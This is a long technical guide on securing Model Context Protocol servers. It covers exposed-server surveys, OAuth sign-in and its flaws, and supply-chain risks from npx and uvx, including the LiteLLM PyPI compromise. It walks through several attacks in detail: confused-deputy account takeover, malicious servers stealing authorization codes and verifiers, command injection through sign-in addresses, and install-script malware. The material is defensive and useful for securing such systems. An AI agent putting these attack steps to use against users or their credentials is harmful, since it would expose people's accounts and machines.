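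All these numbers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth run three days later. Padilla attributes most of this to temporary deployments, such as previews that a hosting platform creates for each code change. That's probably right for many of them, but others might have been offline that day, moved to a new address, or added authentication, since a server that began to refuse the handshake would no longer count as confirmed. The number of confirmed servers had also risen from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs, which suggests that the search itself was uneven.

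An operator can learn little from a clean result in an outside survey, because the survey may have missed the server or reached it when it was configured differently. The four requests give a better answer, and they can run automatically after every deployment.

### How much harm open servers do

Most open servers probably expose nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers they found, and most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data. The exception was the customer database with more than 5,000 records. They reported it to the company, and the vulnerability is now publicly listed as CVE-2025-61510.

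They don't say how many servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from the one serious case. Even a very low rate would matter, though. If one open server in a thousand held data like this, the 3,233 open servers they counted would include about three such databases.

The tool names Censys collected suggest greater potential harm, though no one called the tools. Censys matched the names against patterns and identified 1,056 services that appeared to offer direct database queries and 145 that handled email or other messages, like the mail server. About 90 advertised tools for running commands on the machine. Some of these will be demonstrations that aren't connected to real systems, and others are traps. One server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", displayed what looked like a company's API keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy or a fabricated test.

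In Padilla's data, only 9 of the 41 servers rated critical in the third run (22%) had disappeared three days later, compared with 41.6% of all servers. Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers last longer because people depend on them for real work. With only 41 servers, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that open servers vanish before anyone can abuse them.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy systems run by Wiz have already recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including credential theft, command execution and the installation of cryptocurrency-mining software. These records are evidence of what attackers try, but not of how often they succeed against real servers.

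### Products that ship with a known key

LiteLLM also shows how a server can require a key and still be open. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. According to Expert Insights, 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key, which is printed in the installation guides. Of those, 191 required no authentication. The other 103 required a key and would have refused requests with no key or an invented one. An operator who installs a product with a default key should therefore include a request with that key in the test.

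An attacker can do more than run up the owner's model bill. A gateway like this can hold keys for many model providers. Shriki also describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-59821, in a feature that lets administrators add their own code for checking requests. An attacker who had already got past authentication, for example with a default key that nobody had changed, could use the flaw to run commands with full control of the host and then steal credentials for the company's cloud account.

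The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It added LiteLLM on 2 September 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). A month earlier it had added Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. The Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, 2026). According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), it affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and let attackers without an account run their own code by combining several functions of Langflow's programming interface.

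Langflow can also log visitors in automatically, depending on its settings. `curl` may not reveal this, because Langflow has a login system and may correctly reject a bad token. The operator can check by opening its address in a private browser window, where no earlier session is stored. If the workflows appear without a password prompt, strangers can see them too.

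## Adding authentication to a remote server

An operator whose server fails the tests can require a secret key, have every user sign in through OAuth, or let a company's identity provider decide who gets access. Any of these would stop strangers from sending mail through the mail server. They differ in how much work they take and in what the operator has to do when a credential leaks or an employee leaves.

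### Choosing a method

With a static key, the operator generates a long random string and gives it to the people or programs that need access. Each client sends the key in a header with every request, and the server compares it with its own copy. Zhou and colleagues associate keys with servers that have a single user or a few callers set up by hand. Keys offer no standard way for a user to sign in, give consent or link an account.

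If all callers share one key, the server can't tell them apart, and an operator who wants to shut out one caller has to send all the others a new key. Giving each caller a separate key solves both problems. The operator can then shut out one caller by deleting that caller's key, which stops working at the next request.

A key usually has no expiry date, so a leaked one keeps working until somebody notices. Clients have leaked keys by following redirects. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that affected versions of the Python SDK's HTTP client followed redirects to any host and sent custom headers, such as an API key, with the request. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German trade report, describes the same flaw in the TypeScript client, fixed in versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0. It advises anyone who can't rule out such a redirect to replace the key.

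With OAuth, each user gets a separate access token, which suits a mail server with many mailboxes. To revoke access, the operator cancels the user's refresh token, the longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens. The current access token may still work until it expires, because many servers check only its signature and expiry time, without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. If tokens last ten minutes, a dismissed employee could have up to ten more minutes of access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore recommends short-lived access tokens.

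Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, lets the employer, rather than the user, approve an application's connection to a server. Suppose an employee, Ana, signs in to her AI application with her company account. At the application's request, the company's identity provider, which handles staff logins, issues a signed statement that Ana may use the mail server through this application. The application then exchanges the statement for an access token at the mail server's authorization server. Ana sees no consent page because an administrator has already approved the connection. The extension works only if the application, the identity provider and the authorization server all support it.

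| Method | Suits | How to revoke access | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | One owner, or a few known callers | Delete the caller's key from the server | At the next request |
| OAuth for each user | Many users with their own accounts or data | Cancel the user's grant at the authorization server | When the current access token expires, or at once if the server checks each token with the authorization server |
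| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | A company that wants administrators to control staff access | Remove the user or application from the identity provider's policy | When the current access token expires, if the client holds no refresh token |

A company with many servers can also check tokens at a gateway in front of them, but it still has to choose one of these methods to authenticate callers.

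### Signing in to the mail server

Suppose Ana adds a mail server, `https://mail.example.com/mcp`, to an AI application that has never used it. The mail server relies on an authorization server at `https://login.example.com`. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specifies what happens next.

The client sends a request without a token, and the mail server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
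WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://mail.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
                         scope="mail:read"
```

Refusing unauthenticated requests prevents strangers from using the tools. The `scope` value specifies the permission the client needs. If a client requests only `mail:read`, someone who steals its token can't use it to send mail.

Next comes discovery. The client fetches the address in the header and receives a short document:

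```json
{
  "resource": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"]
}
```

The client then fetches a second document from `login.example.com`. This document lists the addresses of the sign-in page and the token endpoint, where clients exchange codes for tokens. It also names its issuer, the authorization server it belongs to. The client must check that the issuer matches the address it looked up, because otherwise an attacker could serve a document in another server's name. The client then records the issuer for later.

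During discovery, the MCP server chooses which addresses the client will fetch. A malicious server could send the client to a machine on the client's internal network, or to the address where a cloud provider issues credentials to its virtual machines. This attack is called server-side request forgery, and it is most dangerous for clients that run in a company's data centre or cloud account. Model Context Protocol's security guide advises clients to require HTTPS, block private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

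The client also needs a client ID, which the authorization server links to an application's name and its permitted return addresses. This registration prevents an attacker from using a known application's ID with a different return address, if the authorization server compares the addresses exactly.

Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret called a code verifier. It sends only a hash of the secret, which nobody can feasibly reverse. This method, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), protects against theft of the authorization code, the temporary code that Ana's browser will carry back to the client. A thief who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the verifier. If the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE, the client must stop.

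The browser then opens an address like this one, shown with line breaks and without the usual URL encoding:

```text
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://app.example.net/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:8765/callback
  &resource=https://mail.example.com/mcp
  &scope=mail:read
  &state=RANDOM_VALUE
  &code_challenge=HASH_OF_THE_VERIFIER
  &code_challenge_method=S256
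```

Ana signs in and decides whether to approve the application. Her consent protects against an attacker who registers their own client and sends her a link to approve it. This works only if the consent page gives her enough information to notice the attack, so the page should show where the authorization code will be sent. The `state` value prevents a different attack, in which an attacker sends their own code to Ana's client and connects it to the attacker's account. The client discards any reply whose `state` differs from the one it sent.

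After Ana approves, the browser returns to the client with the code and, ideally, an `iss` value that identifies the authorization server. Before sending the code, the client compares `iss` character by character with the issuer it recorded. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one of the several authorization servers the client uses tries to make it send a code from `login.example.com` to the attacker's token endpoint. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client would send the verifier along with the code.

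A client must reject a reply that lacks `iss` if the authorization server has announced that it sends `iss`. If the server neither announces nor sends it, the client continues without this protection. Model Context Protocol currently only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`, though a future revision is expected to require it.

In the token exchange, the client sends the code, the verifier and the mail server's address to the token endpoint. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash it received earlier, so someone who steals only the code can't exchange it for a token. The server must also accept each code only once, to prevent replay. The client receives an access token, and possibly a refresh token, then repeats its original request with the access token in the `Authorization` header.

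### Checking who the token is for

The mail server now has to check that the authorization server issued the token for it. The intended recipient is called the token's audience. This check blocks the room-booking token from the earlier test, along with any token that another service has leaked. With the Python library PyJWT, a server can check the signature, expiry date, issuer and audience together:

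```python
claims = jwt.decode(
    token,
    signing_key,
    algorithms=["RS256"],
    issuer="https://login.example.com",
    audience="https://mail.example.com/mcp",
    options={"require": ["exp"]},
)
```

Until October 2026, the official TypeScript SDK had no built-in check of a token's audience. KIberblick reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-111771, affected the older package from 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and the newer server package from 2.0.0 to 2.2.0. Updating alone doesn't fix it, because the new check is off by default. Developers have to pass `expectedResource` to `requireBearerAuth()` and return the token's audience from `verifyAccessToken()`. If they do only the first, the server rejects every request with a 401. Developers on an older version can reject tokens with the wrong audience inside `verifyAccessToken()`.

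The check also works only if the authorization server writes a useful audience into the token. Clients must name the server they want a token for, but some authorization servers ignore that name. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a related fault in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. Its OAuth proxy took the audience from a base address in its settings instead of from the client's request, so a token for one MCP server could work on another behind the same proxy. An operator should therefore decode a real token and look at its audience before relying on the check.

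If Ana's token covers only `mail:read` and the model calls `send_mail`, the server should return a 403 that names the missing scope. The client can then ask Ana to approve a new token with both scopes. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all in one response so that Ana doesn't have to approve the same action several times.

A server can fail to keep its users apart even when their tokens are correct. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the TypeScript server package, one client could receive another's answer if the developer had created a single server object at startup and shared it between clients. SDK clients number their requests from 0, so two clients routinely use the same numbers, and the SDK could match a reply to the wrong one. KIberblick notes that the examples for the official middleware packages shared the object in this way. Version 2.3.0 doesn't allow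 this, so an affected server stops working after the update until the developer creates a new object for each request or session.

The Python SDK had a similar weakness. According to GitLab, it routed each request by session identifier without checking that the token belonged to the person who had opened the session. Someone with a valid token of their own and a stolen identifier could send messages in another user's session.

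### Why client registration changed

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with a service by hand and receives a client ID. That works when a few applications connect to a few large services. In MCP, a user may connect any client to any server, and the two developers may never have heard of each other. Dynamic client registration automates this step by letting a client send its name and return addresses to a registration endpoint and immediately receive an ID. The March 2025 revision recommended this method. Zhou and colleagues found that 46.0% of the OAuth servers in their survey advertised a registration endpoint.

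But an endpoint that accepts unknown clients can also register attackers. Anyone can submit the name of a popular AI application with their own return address, and the authorization server has no record to check the claim against. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers Could Have Enabled Account* (2026) reported that the security company Salt Labs had found weaknesses of this kind at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. The article did not name any of the three.

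The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for authorization servers that don't yet support the replacement. Clients that still use it should declare their application type. The identity software vendor Duende Software (2026) advises authorization servers to use that declaration to check return addresses more precisely.

The replacement is a client ID metadata document. The client's developer publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID:

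```json
{
  "client_id": "https://app.example.net/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example AI App",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:8765/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file and checks that it contains the return address from the request. To pair this application's ID with `attacker.example`, an attacker would now have to change the file on the developer's website. The operator can also limit clients to those from a list of allowed domains.

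These documents don't protect return addresses on the user's machine very well. A malicious program on Ana's laptop can present the real application's client ID, listen on a local port and wait for the authorization code. Ana would see the real application's name on the consent page. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends an extra warning when a client has only `localhost` return addresses. The authorization server also has to guard against server-side request forgery, because it fetches an address that an unknown client supplied.

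A company that allows only two AI applications to use its mail server can avoid most of this by registering them by hand and turning the registration endpoint off, which the specification still permits.

### The test of 119 OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well real servers carry out these steps. They started with the 2,428 OAuth servers from their survey and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. After removing duplicates and servers that turned out to be open, they dropped 573 they couldn't test and 7 that returned a code without any action by the user, leaving 119.

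The researchers signed in with their own accounts, using Visual Studio Code's Copilot as the client, and recorded the traffic with a security-testing program. Their software looked for missing protections and sent altered requests, for example with an unregistered client ID or a code it had already used. The researchers confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts by hand, and found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers.

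| Category | Servers affected | Flaw | Servers with this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | 115 (96.6%) | Accepts any return address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | 18 (15.1%) | Uses PKCE with the client but not with the service behind the server | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | | Keeps the client's return address in a `state` value that an attacker can edit | 7 |
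| Open client environment | 102 (85.7%) | Lets clients omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| Open client environment | | Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | Accepts a return address that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | | Uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |

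The counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, ten more than the 325 confirmed instances. The study doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main findings.

The most common flaw is close to how open registration normally works, since an endpoint for unknown clients has to accept return addresses it has never seen. In one of the study's cases, a server for monitoring application errors let anyone register a return address on their own site. An attacker still had to send a user a sign-in link for the new client, but if the user approved it, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the process and holds the verifier. The main remaining defence is the consent page, and on 72 of the 119 servers it didn't show where the code would go.

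I would therefore read the 96.6% as the share of tested servers where the user's judgement is the main safeguard, not the share an attacker could take over at will. The risk is still real, since the researchers obtained nine CVE numbers (identifiers for publicly listed vulnerabilities), seven of them for open registration. They did not take over any real user's account.

The 96.6% also doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general, because the researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration. The 119 they tested make up 4.9% of the OAuth servers in the survey. The 1,310 that advertised no registration endpoint would probably have few flaws of this kind. Of the servers that the researchers couldn't test, 316 had strict company access controls and may be better protected than average. The figures for PKCE and consent pages might apply more broadly, since a server can make those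 mistakes with any type of registration, but nobody has tested the other servers for them.

Two of the most common flaws have simple fixes. An authorization server can refuse any request without a PKCE hash made with the strong `S256` method, and it can show the full return address on the consent page. Restricting return addresses is harder, because an overly strict list also blocks legitimate new clients.

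### Using someone else's authority

The mail server needs its own authorization to use the mail provider behind it. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected users to an outside service in this way. The server must then keep its relationship with the AI application separate from its relationship with the mail provider.

Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which a client sends a mail server a token issued by the mail provider, and the server forwards it to the provider without checking whether it was meant for the mail server. Passthrough saves the developer work, but it lets anyone with a stolen provider token use the mail server as a relay, and the provider's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong party. It also lets callers get around limits that the mail server is supposed to enforce. The mail server therefore needs a separate token for the provider.

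A separate token doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse authority it holds for someone else. It can arise when the mail server lets clients register dynamically but uses one fixed client ID of its own at the mail provider. The attack goes like this:

1. Ana connects her own AI application and approves the mail server at the provider. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
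2. An attacker registers a new client with the mail server, using a return address on the attacker's site, and sends Ana a link.
3. Ana clicks. The mail server passes her browser on to the provider under its usual client ID.
4. The provider finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code back to the mail server.
5. The mail server creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
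6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the mail server as Ana.

Ana approved her own application, and the provider treated that as approval for the attacker's, because both applications appear to the provider as "the mail server". To prevent this, the mail server must show its own consent page for each new client before it sends the browser to the provider. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address. When the browser comes back from the provider, the server must also confirm that this same browser approved this client. Without this check, an attacker can approve the page in their own browser and then send Ana directly to the provider.

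These mistakes have affected real products. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes account takeovers that needed only one click from the victim, on servers that shared one client ID and handled consent badly. The company reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. FastMCP then had the problem twice. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) covers its use with Microsoft's Entra ID, which doesn't support dynamic registration, so the FastMCP server had to act as the authorization server. Five months later, GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026) reported that the framework's OAuth proxy didn't verify consent when the browser returned from GitHub. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications a user has already authorized.

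An attacker can also tamper with the second relationship directly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one database management server put the client's return address in the `state` value it sent to the outside service. An attacker could edit the address and send the link to a user, and the server would forward the resulting code to the attacker. A server can prevent this by sending a random `state` value and keeping the return address in its own records.

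### When the server attacks the client

The client follows the server's directions to a sign-in page before the user has approved anything, so a malicious server can use those directions to carry out an attack.

One flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-6514, affected mcp-remote, a proxy that lets applications that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The primary advisory, JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rates its severity 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. During discovery, mcp-remote received the address of the sign-in page from the server and asked the operating system to open it without checking that it was an ordinary web address. On Windows, mcp-remote passed the address through PowerShell, a command interpreter, so a server could put a command in the address and the user's machine would run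 it.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) demonstrated full command execution on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had limited control over the options passed to them. If the user connected over plain HTTP, an attacker on the same network could also exploit the flaw by changing a legitimate server's reply in transit. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixes the flaw.

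The second flaw, in the official Python SDK, exposed credentials (maintainers' advisory GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99). According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), affected clients didn't always check the sign-in details they received from servers. A malicious server could present metadata that named the user's real authorization server and sign-in page but listed the attacker's token endpoint. After the user signed in on the real page, the client sent the attacker the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and the client secret, which is a long-lived password for the application itself. The attacker could use these to get a valid token from the real service. The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test.

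Comparing `iss` after sign-in doesn't stop this version of the attack, because the real authorization server sends its real name, which matches the name in the attacker's metadata. Model Context Protocol warns that the comparison is worthless if the recorded issuer came from an unvalidated source, so the client has to know which issuer to expect before it fetches the document. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reported on 31 July 2026 that that SDK version performed no issuer validation. Billieres also published a proof of concept for what appears to be the same attack, and it required only that the victim connect a client to the attacker's server.

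The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. It didn't affect servers built with the SDK or clients that only use stdio. For programs that sign in without a person present, the advisory says that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", the setting that ties credentials to one authorization server. The only warning about this in version 1.30.0 is a type that Python hides by default. Developers should also clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because the old ones aren't tied to an authorization server. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they need to replace its secret and revoke its tokens.

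### What a sign-in leaves unproved

Zhou and colleagues assume in their threat model that the MCP server, the authorization server and the services behind them are uncompromised. The assumption suits a study of how attackers get past a sign-in, but a user connecting to an unfamiliar server can't rely on it. The dishonest mail operator described earlier would pass every check in the OAuth flow, and if Ana gave that operator access to her mailbox, the provider would issue a genuine token.

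Ana can limit the damage by granting permission only to read, or only to create drafts if the provider offers that. If she changes her mind, removing the server from her AI application may not be enough, because the operator may still hold the provider's token. She has to revoke the mail server's access in her mail provider's account settings, and this won't delete any mail the operator has already copied.

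## Launching a local server with npx or uvx

A local server over stdio has no sign-in page, because its only caller is the client that started it. The risk to the user starts when the AI application runs the launch command in its configuration file. With `npx` or `uvx`, that command can download code published minutes ago and run it with the user's permissions before the client sends any MCP messages.

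### From the configuration file to a running process

The mail server's configuration entry tells the client to run `npx -y example-mail-server`, with the mail provider's key in its `env` block. When Ana opens her AI application, the launch goes roughly like this:

1. The client reads the entry and starts `npx` as a child process, with the arguments and the variables from `env`.
2. npx works out which version the name `example-mail-server` refers to.
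3. It looks for a copy of that version on the machine.
4. If there is none, it downloads the server and its dependencies, along with everything those dependencies need.
5. npm may run install scripts, which are commands that a package's author wants to run during installation.
6. npx starts the server's program, and the client begins to exchange messages with it.

For Python servers, uvx follows the same sequence except for the install scripts. Most Python packages come as wheels, archives that uvx only has to unpack. If a publisher offers only source code, uvx has to build the package first, and the build can run any code the package contains.

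The client can't list the server's tools until the last step is complete. MCP Directory's *npm supply-chain attacks and MCP* (2026) points out that tool approval prompts therefore can't stop an install script. They don't restrain the server process either, because it can open files without a tool call.

Like any local server, that process has all of Ana's rights, and it can read any environment variables the application passes on. Every dependency runs inside the same process with the same access. Even if the mail server's own code only uses one folder, a hostile dependency can bypass that limit.

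uvx does put each server in a virtual environment, a separate folder of Python packages. Astral, the company that develops uvx, describes this environment as isolated from the current project. The isolation prevents conflicts between package versions, but it doesn't restrict what the server can read or where it can send data.

### What `-y` approves

If someone types `npx example-mail-server` in a terminal and the package isn't installed, npx shows the package and version it will install and waits for confirmation. According to npm's documentation, this prompt protects people who mistype a package name. The `-y` flag, short for `--yes`, skips the prompt.

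Deleting `-y` from the configuration doesn't restore npx's installation prompt. npx applies `--yes` whenever its standard input isn't a terminal, and in a stdio launch that input is a pipe from the client. A user who wants to see the prompt can run the command once in a terminal, without `-y`, before adding it to the configuration. The prompt shows only the requested package, not its dependencies.

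uvx has no such prompt, so its launch commands need no equivalent flag.

### When npx fetches a newer version

Chi warns in *npx MCP server install is not installation* that the usual `npx` configuration downloads and runs code from npm on every client start. Many guides to MCP security give similar warnings. The claim is partly right for npx and mostly wrong for uvx.

If the configuration gives only a package name, npx first looks in the current project and uses any version it finds there, so the version that runs can depend on the folder from which the application starts the server. npx also accepts a copy that the user has installed globally.

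Most MCP servers aren't installed in either place, so npx checks its own cache, a folder at `~/.npm/_npx`, and compares the cached copy with the version the registry currently offers. As npm (2026) explains in a change to the code, npx skips the installation if the two match. Otherwise, it installs the new version. npx therefore doesn't download the server at every launch, but it will run a new release without any change to the configuration. Registry information in npm's ordinary cache can delay the update slightly, and the `prefer-online` setting forces an immediate check.

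The publisher decides which release counts as the newest by attaching the label `latest` to it. Anyone who takes over the publisher's account can move that label.

An exact version, such as `example-mail-server@1.4.2`, prevents this kind of update. With a range such as `example-mail-server@^1`, which allows any version from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, npx may run either an old cached version or a newer one. jeff-an (2024), in *[BUG] npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*, reported that npx kept running an old cached version although a newer one fitted the range. The npm maintainers couldn't reproduce this, but one of them found a line of code that probably caused it, and wrote in the thread that the npx cache should update when a newer version is available, since users have no direct access to it.

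### When uvx does

On the first launch, uvx installs the latest version of the server. After that, according to Astral's documentation, it keeps using the cached version, even if a newer one has been released, until the user requests a different version or the cache is pruned or refreshed. If the user has installed the server permanently with `uv tool install`, uvx runs that copy by default.

Adding `@latest` makes uvx look for the newest release and refresh its cache. Some setup guides include this suffix, and anyone who copies it loses the cache's protection.

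| Package argument | With npx | With uvx |
|---|---|---|
| `example-mail-server` | Uses a copy in the project or a global copy if there is one. Otherwise checks for a new release and installs it | Installs the latest version the first time, then reuses the cached version |
| `example-mail-server@latest` | Runs the release labelled `latest` | Gets the latest version and refreshes the cache |
| `example-mail-server@1.4.2` | Runs 1.4.2 | Runs 1.4.2 |

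Automated builds often start on an empty machine with no cache from earlier runs, so npx or uvx has to download the server again. Containers that start without a saved cache have the same problem. Willison's *uvx github actions cache* shows a build configuration that saves uv's cache between runs and switches uv to offline mode when it finds the saved copy.

### Install scripts in current npm

For most of npm's history, a package could run a script on the user's machine during installation, and so could each of its dependencies. Some packages need this to compile code for the user's processor. Install scripts are useful to attackers because they run even if the server never uses the package.

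axios is a library for sending web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026, according to MCP Directory, an attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published a version with a new dependency that axios's own code never used. The dependency's install script downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and then deleted itself. If Ana's mail server had used axios, launching it for the first time while the malicious version was available could have infected her laptop, even if the server's author had done nothing wrong.

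The current version of npm, npm 12, now blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (July 2026). It also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or web addresses instead of the registry. The Git restriction closes a way around the script block. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (February 2026) explained that a Git dependency could include a settings file that made npm run another program in place of `git`, even with `--ignore-scripts`.

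Many users still have an older npm. Versions from 11.16.0 onward warn about the scripts but still run them. npm usually comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In July, the main development branch of Node.js (2026) still contained npm 11.18.0. Running `npm --version` in a terminal shows which version the terminal uses. The AI application may use a different copy of Node.js, so it's worth checking that one too.

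In npm 12, a server that needs an install script may fail to start. The user can allow the script for one package by adding `--allow-scripts=PACKAGE` before the server's name. The setting `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` allows install scripts for every package, and a copied configuration shouldn't contain it.

A malicious package can still do harm when install scripts are blocked. The last step of the launch runs the server's program, which loads its dependencies as it starts, so malicious code in any of them can run then.

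### A fixed version with loose dependencies

Suppose Ana changes her configuration to `example-mail-server@1.4.2`. She now always gets the same release of the mail server, but that release comes with a list of requirements, which might include this:

```json
"dependencies": {
  "example-mail-parser": "^2.3.0"
}
```

The `^` allows any later 2.x version of the parser. If Ana first launches the server on Monday, npx might install parser 2.3.4. Her colleague, who first launches it on Friday, might get 2.4.0. Both run mail server 1.4.2, and neither has chosen a parser version. The parser's own dependencies can vary in the same way.

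Developers usually avoid this problem in their own projects with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package the project uses. But the lock file normally isn't published with the package, so, as FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains, it doesn't protect people who install the package. npm leaves `package-lock.json` out of published packages, and a Python package's published requirements don't include its `uv.lock`.

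FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, learned this from an attack on one of its own machines.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier, is also available as a Python package, `litellm`, that other programs use to reach many model providers. In March 2026 attackers obtained a token for publishing the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project used Trivy in its automated checks. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, with no matching releases in LiteLLM's code repository.

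An engineer at FutureSearch had a mostly unused MCP server, `futuresearch-mcp-legacy`, configured in the code editor Cursor. The server depended on `litellm` without pinning a version. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* gives a timeline for 24 March, and PyPI's report gives the time of the quarantine.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload `litellm` 1.82.7 |
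| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | Cursor runs `uvx futuresearch-mcp-legacy`, and uvx downloads `litellm` 1.82.8 |
| 11:07 | The malware starts to install a permanent copy of itself |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the frozen Mac to restart |
| 11:40 | The engineer identifies the malware |
| 11:58 | The engineer confirms that PyPI still offers the package and reports it |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
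| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, which blocks new downloads |

The engineer hadn't asked for an update or called a tool. Cursor reconnected to its MCP servers by itself, six minutes after the upload.

Version 1.82.8 of `litellm` contained malware in a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files every time it starts, so the malware ran even if the server never used `litellm`. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware collected private keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell history, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. The MCP server could read all of these because it ran as the user.

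The theft produced no visible symptoms, but the engineer noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. The malware started another Python process, which read the same `.pth` file and started another, until the Mac had about 11,000 processes and stopped responding. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* recalls that a request for network access appeared at about the same time. The request was under Cursor's name, so it would not have pointed to `litellm`.

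When the engineer asked Claude Code to investigate, it first concluded that the strange processes were a normal part of its own operation. It found the malicious file only after the engineer had asked it several times to keep looking. The file was in uv's cache, a folder few users ever open. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, credits FutureSearch's Callum McMahon with reporting the attack.

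FutureSearch says the damage was minimal and no user data leaked. The restart interrupted the installation of the permanent copy, but the credentials may already have left the machine, so the engineer had to treat them as stolen.

### How long the bad versions were available

Published estimates of how long the backdoored LiteLLM package was available range from 40 minutes, LiteLLM's own figure, to about three hours. FutureSearch first reported 46 minutes, with a quarantine at 11:25, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine near 13:38. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

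PyPI's figure is the most reliable, and FutureSearch's records support it. The engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after its supposed quarantine. PyPI also says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, when FutureSearch's log records the email to PyPI.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two bad versions in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted over 119,000 in the longer window of 152 minutes. Many of these came from automated builds, so they don't correspond to 119,000 people. PyPI estimates that `litellm` normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. About 46% of the expected installations therefore got a bad version, which fits PyPI's conclusion that 40% to 50% took whatever release was newest.

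### Which launches would have been hit

Whether a launch was affected depended on when it happened, the server's requirements and the state of the cache. Except where noted, the table assumes the server accepts any version of `litellm`, like FutureSearch's.

| Launch with uvx on 24 March | Result |
|---|---|
| Server started before 10:39 and left running | Not affected |
| New installation between 10:39 and 10:52 | Gets 1.82.7, whose malware runs only if the server loads LiteLLM's proxy module |
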